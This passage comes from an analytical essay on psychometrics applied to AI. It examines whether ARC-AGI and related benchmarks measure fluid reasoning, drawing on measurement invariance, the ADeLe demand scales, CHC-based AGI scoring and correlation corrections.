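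The nine tasks included no standard reasoning test, because such tests are hard to repeat a hundred times. Daily fluctuations are only indirect evidence of mental processes, because they may come from changes in motivation. Still, the results make it hard to assume that the structure found across a group also holds within each member. A high loading for ARC-AGI, whether among people or AI models, would not show that any one model contains a component that does fluid reasoning.

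### How AI systems solve ARC tasks

If machines solve the items differently from people, their scores may depend on different things. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such differences by asking OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the output grid for each task and state the rule in words. The tasks came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-type tasks built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

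The models received each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it correctly. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the colour's digit, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle, which Claude found by taking the second smallest of the least frequent digits.

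When o3 was given the grids as text and could run computer code, it got 76 per cent of them right, compared with 73 per cent for people in an earlier study. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did a similar share of Gemini's, 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is slightly too low because the researchers could not classify 19 per cent of the human rules. Excluding those raises it to 9 per cent, still far below o3's.

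The model might not have used the rule it stated, but the output grid matched that rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. A bigger problem is that people worked from coloured pictures and the models from digits. People might also use number tricks if they had only digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The three models are also far behind today's best, so the percentages may no longer be typical.

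In a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, the same team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which left the puzzles' rules and the reasoning they require unchanged. In two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the model scored 77 and 81 per cent with digits but 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23 per cent to 17 and 13 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the usual digits, though the symbols may instead be harder for the model to read as a grid.

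Training could explain a dependence on the usual format. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could make ARC tasks familiar to a model without seeing any private ones. They could ask a model to generate and solve similar tasks, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. After millions of tasks, the model has seen a close match for almost any new one and hardly needs to adapt. The ARC Prize Foundation cites as evidence of such training that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. This is strong evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

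Competition entries rely openly on such preparation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It also describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, which trains on each puzzle separately and solves 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

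Other systems write programs. Chakravorty, Manik and Altaner (2026) show a simplified example in *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?*, a talk about competing on ARC-AGI-2. The model guesses that the rule is a reflection, writes a program that reflects the grid, and runs it on an example pair. The output is wrong, so the model tries a program in which objects fall, and submits that program once it reproduces the example. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq built a similar system, which uses GPT-5.2 and also combines several independent runs.

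AI systems differ in their methods from one another as well as from people. CompressARC and a large language model might get the same score for different reasons, so invariance could fail even among AI systems.

### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) generalize these doubts in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare giving a human test to an AI system to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. Test-makers choose and calibrate their questions on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, and the factor loadings may be wrong for anyone or anything else. The trait a test measures may also have no counterpart in a machine, because psychologists derived it from how people behave.

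Sühr and colleagues use a personality question as their worked example. It asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the question loads .60 on open-mindedness. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was .25. Open-mindedness thus explains 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers to the question and about 6 per cent in GPT-4's.

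This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human loading comes from differences among 470 people, whereas the GPT-4 loading comes from random variation among 100 runs of one model. The daily testing study found that even in humans, variation between people can have a different structure from variation within one person. The researchers also had to leave out 18 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. They concede that treating one model as a population is disputable.

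Results from personality questionnaires may also be weak evidence about puzzle-solving ability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which three language models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. The questions also did not group into the five usual personality traits. A tendency to agree can distort self-reports, but it cannot produce a correct ARC grid.

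The objection is more persuasive when Sühr and colleagues apply it to comparisons between AI models. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Developers could raise a model's average score by training it further on law, but it would be absurd to say this raised its general intelligence. The same gain would mean something different in a model that had improved at everything. ARC-AGI has the same weakness if some developers train on ARC-like puzzles much more than others.

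The researchers still accept benchmarks as a way to rank models and track progress, but they object to calling the scores measurements of a human trait. They want new traits defined from the ways AI systems differ. Their arguments support a narrower conclusion than the one in their title: nobody should treat an AI system's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait without checking that the test works in machines, and some tests might pass that check.

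### A flawed test of CHC on language models

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims to show that CHC itself does not carry over to language models. Reddy gave language models questions on fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, and marked every answer twice. One method gave credit only for an exact match with the expected answer. For the other, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only .175, and Reddy concludes that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

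A marking error would explain the results better. All eight models scored 100 per cent for exact matches on the knowledge questions, but the judge gave them between 25 and 62 per cent. An answer identical to the correct one must contain the right idea, so at least one set of marks must be wrong. Reddy calls the pattern statistically impossible under valid measurement, but blames the CHC framework. The paper's example shows the opposite pattern, with a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France getting 0 for exact match and 1 from the judge. The abstract also contradicts itself, describing exact-match accuracy on knowledge tasks as close to zero and then as 100 per cent. The printed marking instructions give 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers.

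The low correlation also owes much to the knowledge questions. On fluid reasoning alone, the two methods correlated .685.

The IQ scores are no more reliable. Four of the eight models have IQs of exactly 85, 100 or 115, and two methods of calculation gave the same result. Claude 3 Opus has an IQ of 85 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121, although the judge gave Claude higher marks on all four abilities. The paper gives no source for the human averages needed to calculate an IQ. Its list of nine models includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice.

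Even if the marking had been correct, the study could not have supported its conclusion. No people answered the questions, and Reddy did no factor analysis, so there are no loadings or intercepts to compare between people and machines. The study compares two ways of marking the same answers and provides no useful evidence on whether CHC factors apply to AI.

### When a different route is still reasoning

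Defenders of cognitive tests for AI can accept that machines use different methods from people. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike the human one shows a lack of real competence. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add even if people use a different procedure, but a model that looks up memorized sums cannot, because it will fail on sums it has never seen. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general and flexible the method is.

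*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) uses digital and mechanical clocks to warn that equal results do not imply equal mechanisms. This is correct, but both clocks tell the time despite their different mechanisms. Similarly, measurement invariance requires scores to relate to ability in the same way in both groups, but it does not require both groups to use the same process. Carroll was cautious about inferring shared processes from shared factors even in people. A different process is therefore a reason to suspect that invariance fails, but not proof.

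Generality is a useful standard for the ARC cases. Gemini's rule about colour numbers does not meet it, because changing the arbitrary numbering could change the answer. The model that guesses a rule, tests it on an example and revises it does much better by this standard. A person who did the same with pencil and paper would be using induction in the CHC sense. Training on millions of similar puzzles is harder to classify, since the resulting methods might work for any ARC-type task and for little else.

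The evidence on generality is mixed. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks and examined AI models' internal representations of them. Tasks that required moving objects often clustered together even when their rules were quite different, and so did tasks that required recolouring or removing objects. This suggests that the models represented some operations in a general way, though not necessarily the spatial concepts, such as inside and outside, that organize the benchmark. But the models were inconsistent. The best one produced 63 per cent of individual output grids correctly, yet every model got all ten test grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of tasks. A solver that either applied a task's rule perfectly or failed completely would have scored the same on both measures.

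*PotARCin* (2026) tested whether models can tell valid output grids from invalid ones. On public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, every model scored well above what always answering "invalid" would have scored. On new tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19 per cent, when always answering "invalid" would have scored 16. The new tasks were also harder, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop.

Low scores can also be misleading. When Beger and colleagues presented their tasks as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule in 40 per cent of cases but produced the right grid in only 29 per cent. It often had trouble recognizing the size of the grid. Millière and Rathkopf call such obstacles auxiliary factors, meaning influences on performance other than the ability being tested. In the invariance equation, these factors could lower the intercept for machines, making machines seem worse at reasoning than they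 are.

### What a test of invariance needs

Researchers can test invariance, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) did for personality questions, using language models set up to answer as particular people would. In some conditions the questions grouped as expected. In others they did so only after the researchers removed one or more questions, and sometimes the structure did not match. Because each digital twin imitates a different person, such a study has a ready-made sample of varied respondents, which an ability test for AI systems lacks.

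If each item has the same intercept and slope for people and AI models, items that are hard for people should usually be hard for models, so comparing item difficulty partly tests that assumption. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how long people spent on 100 puzzles with how much text AI models generated while reasoning about them. Within a type of puzzle, the same puzzles tended to be difficult for both. Across types the correlation was negative, because arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares AI models with children, agreement was weak even within tasks. For example, mentally rotating flat shapes was easier than rotating solid ones for the children, but harder for the models. A total score over such items would probably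 not mean the same thing for people and models.

For ARC-AGI, a full test would require people and AI systems to do the same tasks under the same conditions, including the number of attempts, the tools allowed and whether the tasks are presented as pictures or digits. Both groups would also need to take several marker tests of fluid reasoning and of other abilities. ARC-AGI scores alone cannot show whether a 20-point gap between people and machines reflects a difference in ability or in intercept. To put ability on a common scale, at least some markers must work the same way in both groups, as the example with intercepts of 20 and 60 assumed. The data cannot fully confirm this assumption, but researchers can check whether the results change when they rely on different markers.

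Each group should ideally have hundreds of members who vary in ability. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that estimates of item difficulty become unreliable when AI respondents are too alike, especially for easy items that nearly all of them get right. This rules out using ARC-AGI-1 for the best current systems. A suitable sample of AI systems is also hard to find, because many of the thousands of available models derive from a few originals and the set of models keeps changing.

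Researchers must also decide what counts as one system. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on its own and 97.1 per cent with added software that researchers had developed on other games. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the software. The model alone and the model with the software would need separate entries in the data.

With suitable data, researchers would fit one factor model to the human and AI data, at first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between the two groups. They would then require equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and see at which step the fit became clearly worse. Suitable data do not yet exist for either group. The Foundation's human participants took no marker tests, and the study that gave AI models versions of Raven's matrices had only ten models.

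Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers have one advantage over psychologists: they can control what their subjects have learned, for example by giving every model the same extra training on a task. If extra practice on ARC-like puzzles raised ARC-AGI scores but left scores on varied reasoning markers unchanged, the practice would have raised the ARC-AGI intercept without improving fluid reasoning.

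## The view that abilities should be defined first and tasks rated for what they demand

Some researchers list abilities in advance, rate how much of each ability a task demands, and then see how demanding a task has to be before a system fails. On this view, they can measure a system's reasoning without knowing any other system's score, so they don't need the large and varied sample of AI systems that extracting factors requires.

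The most developed version of this view is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, also worked on the 2023 study that found three factors among language models. The team now prefers predefined abilities, partly because factors change whenever the set of models changes.

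### Eighteen scales

ADeLe has 18 scales in three groups.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
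| Knowledge | Everyday life; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences; applied sciences |
| Extraneous demands | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared before); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options.

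The list draws on CHC, Thurstone's factors, and research into animal cognition and AI, as Zhou and colleagues explain in the paper's supplement. They chose not to copy the human hierarchy, and they left out hearing because the first version covers only text.

Three of ADeLe's scales roughly match the core narrow abilities of fluid reasoning in CHC, though none is called fluid reasoning. Abstraction covers induction, logical reasoning covers deduction, and quantitative reasoning has the same name in both. Novelty is part of the CHC definition of fluid reasoning, but ADeLe rates it separately, as atypicality. A good ARC-AGI task should therefore rate high on both abstraction and atypicality.

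### How an item gets its level

Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each of the 16,108 items a level on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which do not include ARC-AGI.

The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level - 1) should be able to solve an item at a given level, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues derived this rule from education statistics, after noticing that the knowledge levels roughly followed the stages from elementary school to graduate study. They then extended it to the other scales without testing people to calibrate those scales.

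One of Zhou and colleagues' examples suggests that the rule does not hold for every ability. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for modelling other minds. By the rule, that would mean only one person in 1,000 could answer correctly, but most five-year-olds can. Level 4 for modelling other minds is therefore probably not comparable with level 4 for natural science. The rule also makes the scales depend on a population, though one of people rather than AI systems.

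### How reliable the ratings are

Five people who co-wrote the paper checked GPT-4o's ratings. They took 50 items for each scale, and three of the five rated each item independently. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels and settled the rest by majority vote.

The measure of agreement, called r_WG, compares the variance among the ratings of an item with the variance expected from random ratings:

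r_WG = 1 - (observed variance / variance of random ratings)

Agreement of .70 is conventionally considered good. The five people averaged .83 before their discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus they reached afterwards averaged .86. Its lowest agreement on any scale was .75.

An average r_WG of .86 is compatible with GPT-4o missing the consensus by one level on most items, and by the rule of thumb one level is a tenfold difference in how many people could solve the item. Random ratings on a six-level scale have a variance of 2.92, and two ratings that are always exactly one level apart have a variance of .5, which gives an r_WG of 1 - .5/2.92, or .83. Averages over hundreds of items should be more accurate than single ratings, provided the errors do not all go in the same direction. It is also unclear whether people who had not worked on the project would agree as closely.

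An earlier version of the paper, under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), answers some of this in advance. It argues that human raters are not a gold standard either, because there are no true levels to compare the ratings with, and that a rubric also gains support if its ratings predict which items a model will get right. The choice of rater seems to matter little among strong models. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the consensus almost as well as GPT-4o (.83), and its ratings were about as useful for prediction. A much smaller model from Meta did worse on both.

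### Reading an ability from a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the demand level at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Epoch's index uses the same kind of curve with benchmark difficulties estimated from many models' scores, whereas ADeLe uses item demand levels assigned by the rater.

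To measure Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences, the researchers first drop every item with a higher rating on any other scale, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. This leaves 3,785 items: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The fitted curve of success against level crosses 50 per cent at 4.3, which is the model's ability on this scale.

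If the slope were 2, the model's ability of 4.3 would give it a 93 per cent chance of success at level 3, 65 per cent at level 4 and 20 per cent at level 5. Averaged over the numbers of items above, these chances come to 62 per cent, which matches the model's actual score. If someone copied the level 5 items 500 times, the score would fall below 40 per cent because the test had become harder. The ability would still be 4.3, and this stability is an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score.

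One weakness of the method is that a level 4 science item may also demand level 4 logic, because the researchers drop only items with a *higher* rating for another ability. If the model fails such an item for lack of logic, its measured science ability falls too.

The other weakness is at the top of the scale, where there are few items. The best models in the study have some abilities above 5, the highest level the rubrics define. To fit the curves, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at a demand of 20, and they give this one point half the total weight. An ability estimate of 6 or 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, so the problem would be much worse with the models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of hard items and propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ items into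 levels up to 10.

### What benchmarks demand

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark demands the abilities its makers say it measures. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. A benchmark's items should average at least level 2 on the abilities it is said to measure, with a standard deviation of at least 1 so that they cover a range of difficulty. They should average below 2 on all other scales. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

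A set of questions from civil service examinations, for example, is meant to measure logical reasoning. It failed the first condition for logic but met it for knowledge of applied sciences and knowledge of social sciences, which it is not meant to measure. MedCalcBench, in which a model calculates medical scores from patients' notes, had a wide range only in attention and scanning. The difficulty of its items seems to depend more on finding the right figures in the notes than on medicine or arithmetic.

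A benchmark can fail the first condition even if every item demands the claimed ability. One made up entirely of level 3 logic problems, for example, would fail for lack of variation. Failing the second condition is better evidence of a flaw, because a high average on another scale means that a model could get items wrong for reasons unrelated to the claimed ability.

Ratings of this kind can also help explain why "reasoning" tests disagree. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.3 per cent on a set of hard olympiad problems. Its abilities were rated 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 for those abilities, while the olympiad problems have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Because its typical abstraction demand is 0, GSM8K can hardly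 be a test of induction. This supports the correlational evidence that Ilić and Gignac were wrong to class it as fluid reasoning.

A demand profile of ARC-AGI would be useful for the same reason. It could show, for instance, whether the larger ARC-AGI-2 grids demand more attention and scanning than abstraction. The profile would still be a judgement about the items, much like the judgements experts make when they assign subtests to CHC abilities.

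### Predicting success on new tasks

ADeLe tests its ratings mainly by whether they predict results. The team tested 15 language models (six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek). For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate from an item's 19 numbers whether the model would get it right. They compared this approach with two methods that use the text of the question instead of the ratings.

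The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones. Each is the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score .50.

| Method | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| A language model trained on the question text | .84 | .79 | .69 |
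| Averaged word vectors from the question text | .81 | .74 | .48 |

Predictions based on the ratings are no better than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they are better on unfamiliar ones. The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. Once the items have ratings, training takes about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

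Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. This seems to be a misreading of GPT-4o's result on familiar tasks, which was .88 on the table's scale, not a percentage of correct predictions.

GPT-4o was the most predictable model even for the two methods that used no ratings, so the fact that it produced the ratings probably doesn't explain why it was easier to predict.

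The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. In the earlier version of the paper, the ratings scored .83 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks, compared with .74 for the trained language model. For o1, the ratings scored .71 and the trained model .70. Since o1 is more similar to current systems than GPT-4o is, the ratings may have largely lost their advantage for those systems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a lack of very hard items and to missing combinations of demands in the 63 tasks, and they expect a larger collection to help.

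### Does good prediction show that the abilities are distinct?

If all 18 ratings were rough estimates of an item's overall difficulty, together they would still predict success quite well, because their errors would partly cancel out. Good prediction is therefore evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but not that a model has 18 separate abilities.

The published results leave this possibility open. The earlier version of the paper reports that six of the specific scales predicted success about as well as the full set, but the 2026 version states that no subset or rival scheme comes close in predictive or explanatory power. The two rival schemes it names, a list of everyday uses of language models and Bloom's taxonomy (a classification of learning goals from education), are not much like CHC. In a later essay urging other researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team writes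 that the initial choice of taxonomy is "not that relevant" if researchers go on to build and test predictive models. If so, prediction gives little reason to prefer ADeLe's list of abilities to another sensible one.

The demand levels are also correlated across items, which is different from abilities being correlated across models. Most of these correlations are low or moderate, but two exceed .80. Both involve abstraction, which is closely tied to logical reasoning and to the scales for monitoring one's own thinking. Abstraction is the scale closest to what ARC-AGI is supposed to measure, and it is one of the hardest to isolate in this collection of items.

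Zhou and colleagues reply that they count two abilities as distinct if people can conceive of many tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other, even if such tasks are rare in current benchmarks. They say they never meant correlations to decide the question. They also argue that a scale can be worth keeping before it separates models. For example, reasoning scales may have provided little information about the models of early 2024, but they became informative once developers began training models to reason step by step.

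Defining abilities first is a reasonable way to choose what to look for, but whether those abilities vary separately in real systems is an empirical question. ADeLe provides some good evidence on it. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even small reasoning models showed these gains, although they knew much less than the large models. If models differed only in one general ability, the weaker models would not have such an advantage on one group of scales. The result supports separating reasoning from knowledge, but it gives little support for separating abstraction from logic.

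No one has estimated factor loadings in any of this work. Zhou and colleagues regard that as a strength, because a model's profile doesn't change when someone releases a new model. But it also means that an abstraction score of 4.2 lacks the convergent evidence a psychologist would want, namely evidence that models with high scores on one set of abstraction items also do well on a different kind of abstraction test.

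### Cattell-Horn-Carroll as a scoring scheme

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. It measures this with an "AGI score" based on ten domains from CHC, each worth 10 per cent. McGrew is a co-author.

The scores below date from 2025, when GPT-5 was new. Each domain has a maximum of 10.

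| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

On-the-spot reasoning is their name for fluid reasoning, and they divide its ten points among five abilities:

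- Induction (4 points). The system takes two private sets of Raven's matrices, once as pictures and once described in words. For each format, a result below the human median earns nothing, one from the 50th up to the 90th percentile earns 1 point, and a higher one earns 2.
- Deduction (2 points). The standard is 86 per cent, the human level, on a set of logic questions called LogiQA 2.0.
- Theory of mind (2 points). The system must reach the human level on two tests of what other people know and believe.
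- Planning (1 point). It must score at least 90 per cent on two planning benchmarks.
- Adaptation (1 point). It must make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.

The list does not quite match the CHC ability. It includes theory of mind and planning, which are not among the core narrow abilities of fluid reasoning, and omits quantitative reasoning, which is. Because of the thresholds, a system at the 49th percentile on Raven's matrices would score 0 for induction despite doing better than almost half of the human comparison group. GPT-4's score of 0 for reasoning is therefore compatible with what Chollet would call non-zero fluid intelligence.

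Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI to their induction test and ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, but neither benchmark counts directly towards the score. They recommend rephrasing the questions to catch memorized answers.

### Are equal weights justified?

The total depends heavily on the weights. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-5 would have scored 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent. If only the three kinds of memory counted, it would have scored 8 out of 30, or 27 per cent. The published 57 per cent lies between these because the scheme assigns three of its ten domains to memory and weights hearing as heavily as reasoning.

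Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as a way to avoid taking a position on which abilities matter most. In people, scores on fluid reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving reasoning more weight. They point out that this need not hold for AI systems, so they do not treat reasoning as a proxy for overall intelligence. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90 per cent in total and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory.

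This is a fair defence of the weights as a convention, and the profile is more informative than the total, but the defence leaves the domains open to question. The evidence that the ten abilities exist comes from correlations among people's test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate factor loadings across AI systems, which could show whether the tests within a domain belong together. Sorting a test into "on-the-spot reasoning" because of what it measures in people therefore assumes part of what a measurement invariance study would have to establish. This assumption matters less if one reads the scheme as a checklist of things an educated adult can do, because a checklist does not require factors.

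### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

Google DeepMind proposed another list in March 2026, with ten cognitive faculties that include perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. Like ADeLe's scales, the faculties come from theory rather than from an analysis of AI scores. The protocol is to give AI systems and a broad sample of adults the same tasks, then report where each system falls in the range of human results for each faculty.

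Comparing a system's score with those of a human sample replaces a rater's guess about how many people could solve an item with a count of how many did. But the result depends on who is in the sample. A system that solves 70 per cent of a set of reasoning problems might be above the median of all adults and below the median of graduates. Treating a system's percentile as its level of reasoning also requires scalar invariance.

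The ADeLe Team considers the DeepMind proposal better grounded than the AGI score, but objects that neither has the general demand scales it thinks they need to explain or predict results well. The human data could still provide something that ADeLe lacks. If the same adults took the tasks for all ten faculties, researchers could estimate the tasks' factor loadings in people and check whether the reasoning tasks belong together before using them to compare machines.

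## How much a correlation with a known test can show

One way to find out whether a benchmark measures fluid reasoning in people is to give them both the benchmark and an established reasoning test and see whether the same people do well on both. Thelen and Wilhelm (2026) gave ARC-AGI items to 100 people, and the scores correlated .63 with scores on a figural reasoning test, which uses shapes instead of words or numbers. The ARC-AGI scores correlated weakly with figural originality, which is typically tested by having people make something out of given shapes and scoring how unusual the results are.

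Thelen and Wilhelm's correlation of .63 is useful evidence because the ARC Prize Foundation did not give its own participants any marker tests. It also fits the Foundation's view well, since two tests that each load .80 on fluid reasoning and have nothing else in common should correlate .80 × .80 = .64. But a correlation of .63 fits several other explanations too.

### What .63 leaves open

With only 100 people, a correlation of .63 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .49 to .74, if it is treated as an ordinary correlation between two sets of scores. Human ability tests of all kinds correlate about .45 to .50 on average, so the bottom of the interval is roughly what we would expect between any two of them.

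A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would not make the figural test a perfect measure of fluid reasoning. Suppose that test correlates .80 with Gf, which is good for a single test. Call the correlation between the new test and the marker *r*₁ and the correlation between the marker and Gf *r*₂. The new test's own correlation with Gf must then lie between these limits:

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 - *r*₁²)(1 - *r*₂²))

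With *r*₁ = .63 and *r*₂ = .80, this is .504 ± .466, or anything from .04 to .97.

The formula has a geometric meaning. If each variable is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of .63 is an angle of about 51 degrees, and .80 is about 37 degrees. If the new test and Gf lie on the same side of the marker, they are 14 degrees apart and correlate .97. If they lie on opposite sides, they are 88 degrees apart and correlate .04, and nearly everything the new test and the marker have in common would be something other than fluid reasoning. Allowing for the confidence interval, the possible correlation between the new test and Gf ranges from -.13 to almost 1.

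Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, accepted applying evidence about an old test to a new one only if the two correlate so highly that neither has much reliable variance of its own. For example, if the new test correlated .95 with the old one, and the old one correlated .95 with Gf, the new test would have to correlate at least .80 with Gf. Agreement that close is uncommon. *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results* (2010) notes that alternative measures of the same construct rarely converge perfectly.

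Visual processing is the most obvious rival explanation for the .63 correlation. Suppose the figural reasoning test loads .6 on Gf and .5 on a visual factor that is independent of Gf. ARC-AGI items that load .8 on Gf and .3 on the visual factor would correlate with it at .6 × .8 + .5 × .3 = .63. Items that load .3 on Gf and .9 on the visual factor would correlate with it at .6 × .3 + .5 × .9, which is also .63. Fluid reasoning would explain 64 per cent of the variance in ARC-AGI scores in the first case and 9 per cent in the second.

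Other markers would separate these cases easily. The loadings below are made up, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Marker test | Loading on Gf | Loading on visual factor | Correlation with ARC-AGI if it is mainly reasoning (.8 and .3) | Correlation with ARC-AGI if it is mainly visual (.3 and .9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figural reasoning | .6 | .5 | .63 | .63 |
| Verbal syllogisms | .7 | 0 | .56 | .21 |
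| Number series | .6 | 0 | .48 | .18 |
| Block rotation | .2 | .7 | .37 | .69 |

Even with only 100 people, a correlation of .56 has a confidence interval of about .41 to .68, and a correlation of .21 has one of about .01 to .39. These intervals don't overlap, so adding one good verbal reasoning test would probably have distinguished these two extreme cases. Distinguishing less extreme mixtures would take more tests and more people.

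### Corrections for error and for range

An observed correlation can also be too low, because random error in either test weakens it. The usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the ARC-AGI items had a reliability of .80 and the figural test .85, the corrected correlation would be .63 / √.68, or .76. If both reliabilities were .70, it would be .90. The correction applies only to correlations between observed scores. A correlation between factors estimated in a model already excludes random error, so correcting it would exaggerate it.

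The correction also raises the lower limit. For ARC-AGI to correlate only .04 with fluid reasoning, it would have to share almost everything in the marker that isn't fluid reasoning, including the marker's random error, and two tests can't share random error. With the reliabilities of .80 and .85, the marker's correlation with Gf rises from .80 to .87. Putting .76 and .87 into the formula gives limits of .34 and .98 for the error-free part of the ARC-AGI scores. This range is still very wide, but it rules out ARC-AGI having almost nothing to do with reasoning. Reliability can also rule out particular explanations. For example, the mainly visual explanation in the table leaves only 10 per cent of the variance for everything else, so it is impossible if the ARC-AGI items have a reliability below .90.

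Correlations also depend on how much the people in the sample differ. If everyone is good at reasoning, there is little variation for a test to track, a problem known as restriction of range. When researchers know how much wider the spread is in the population of interest, they can correct for it. Write *u* for the population's standard deviation on the marker divided by the sample's:

corrected *r* = *ru* / √(1 - *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

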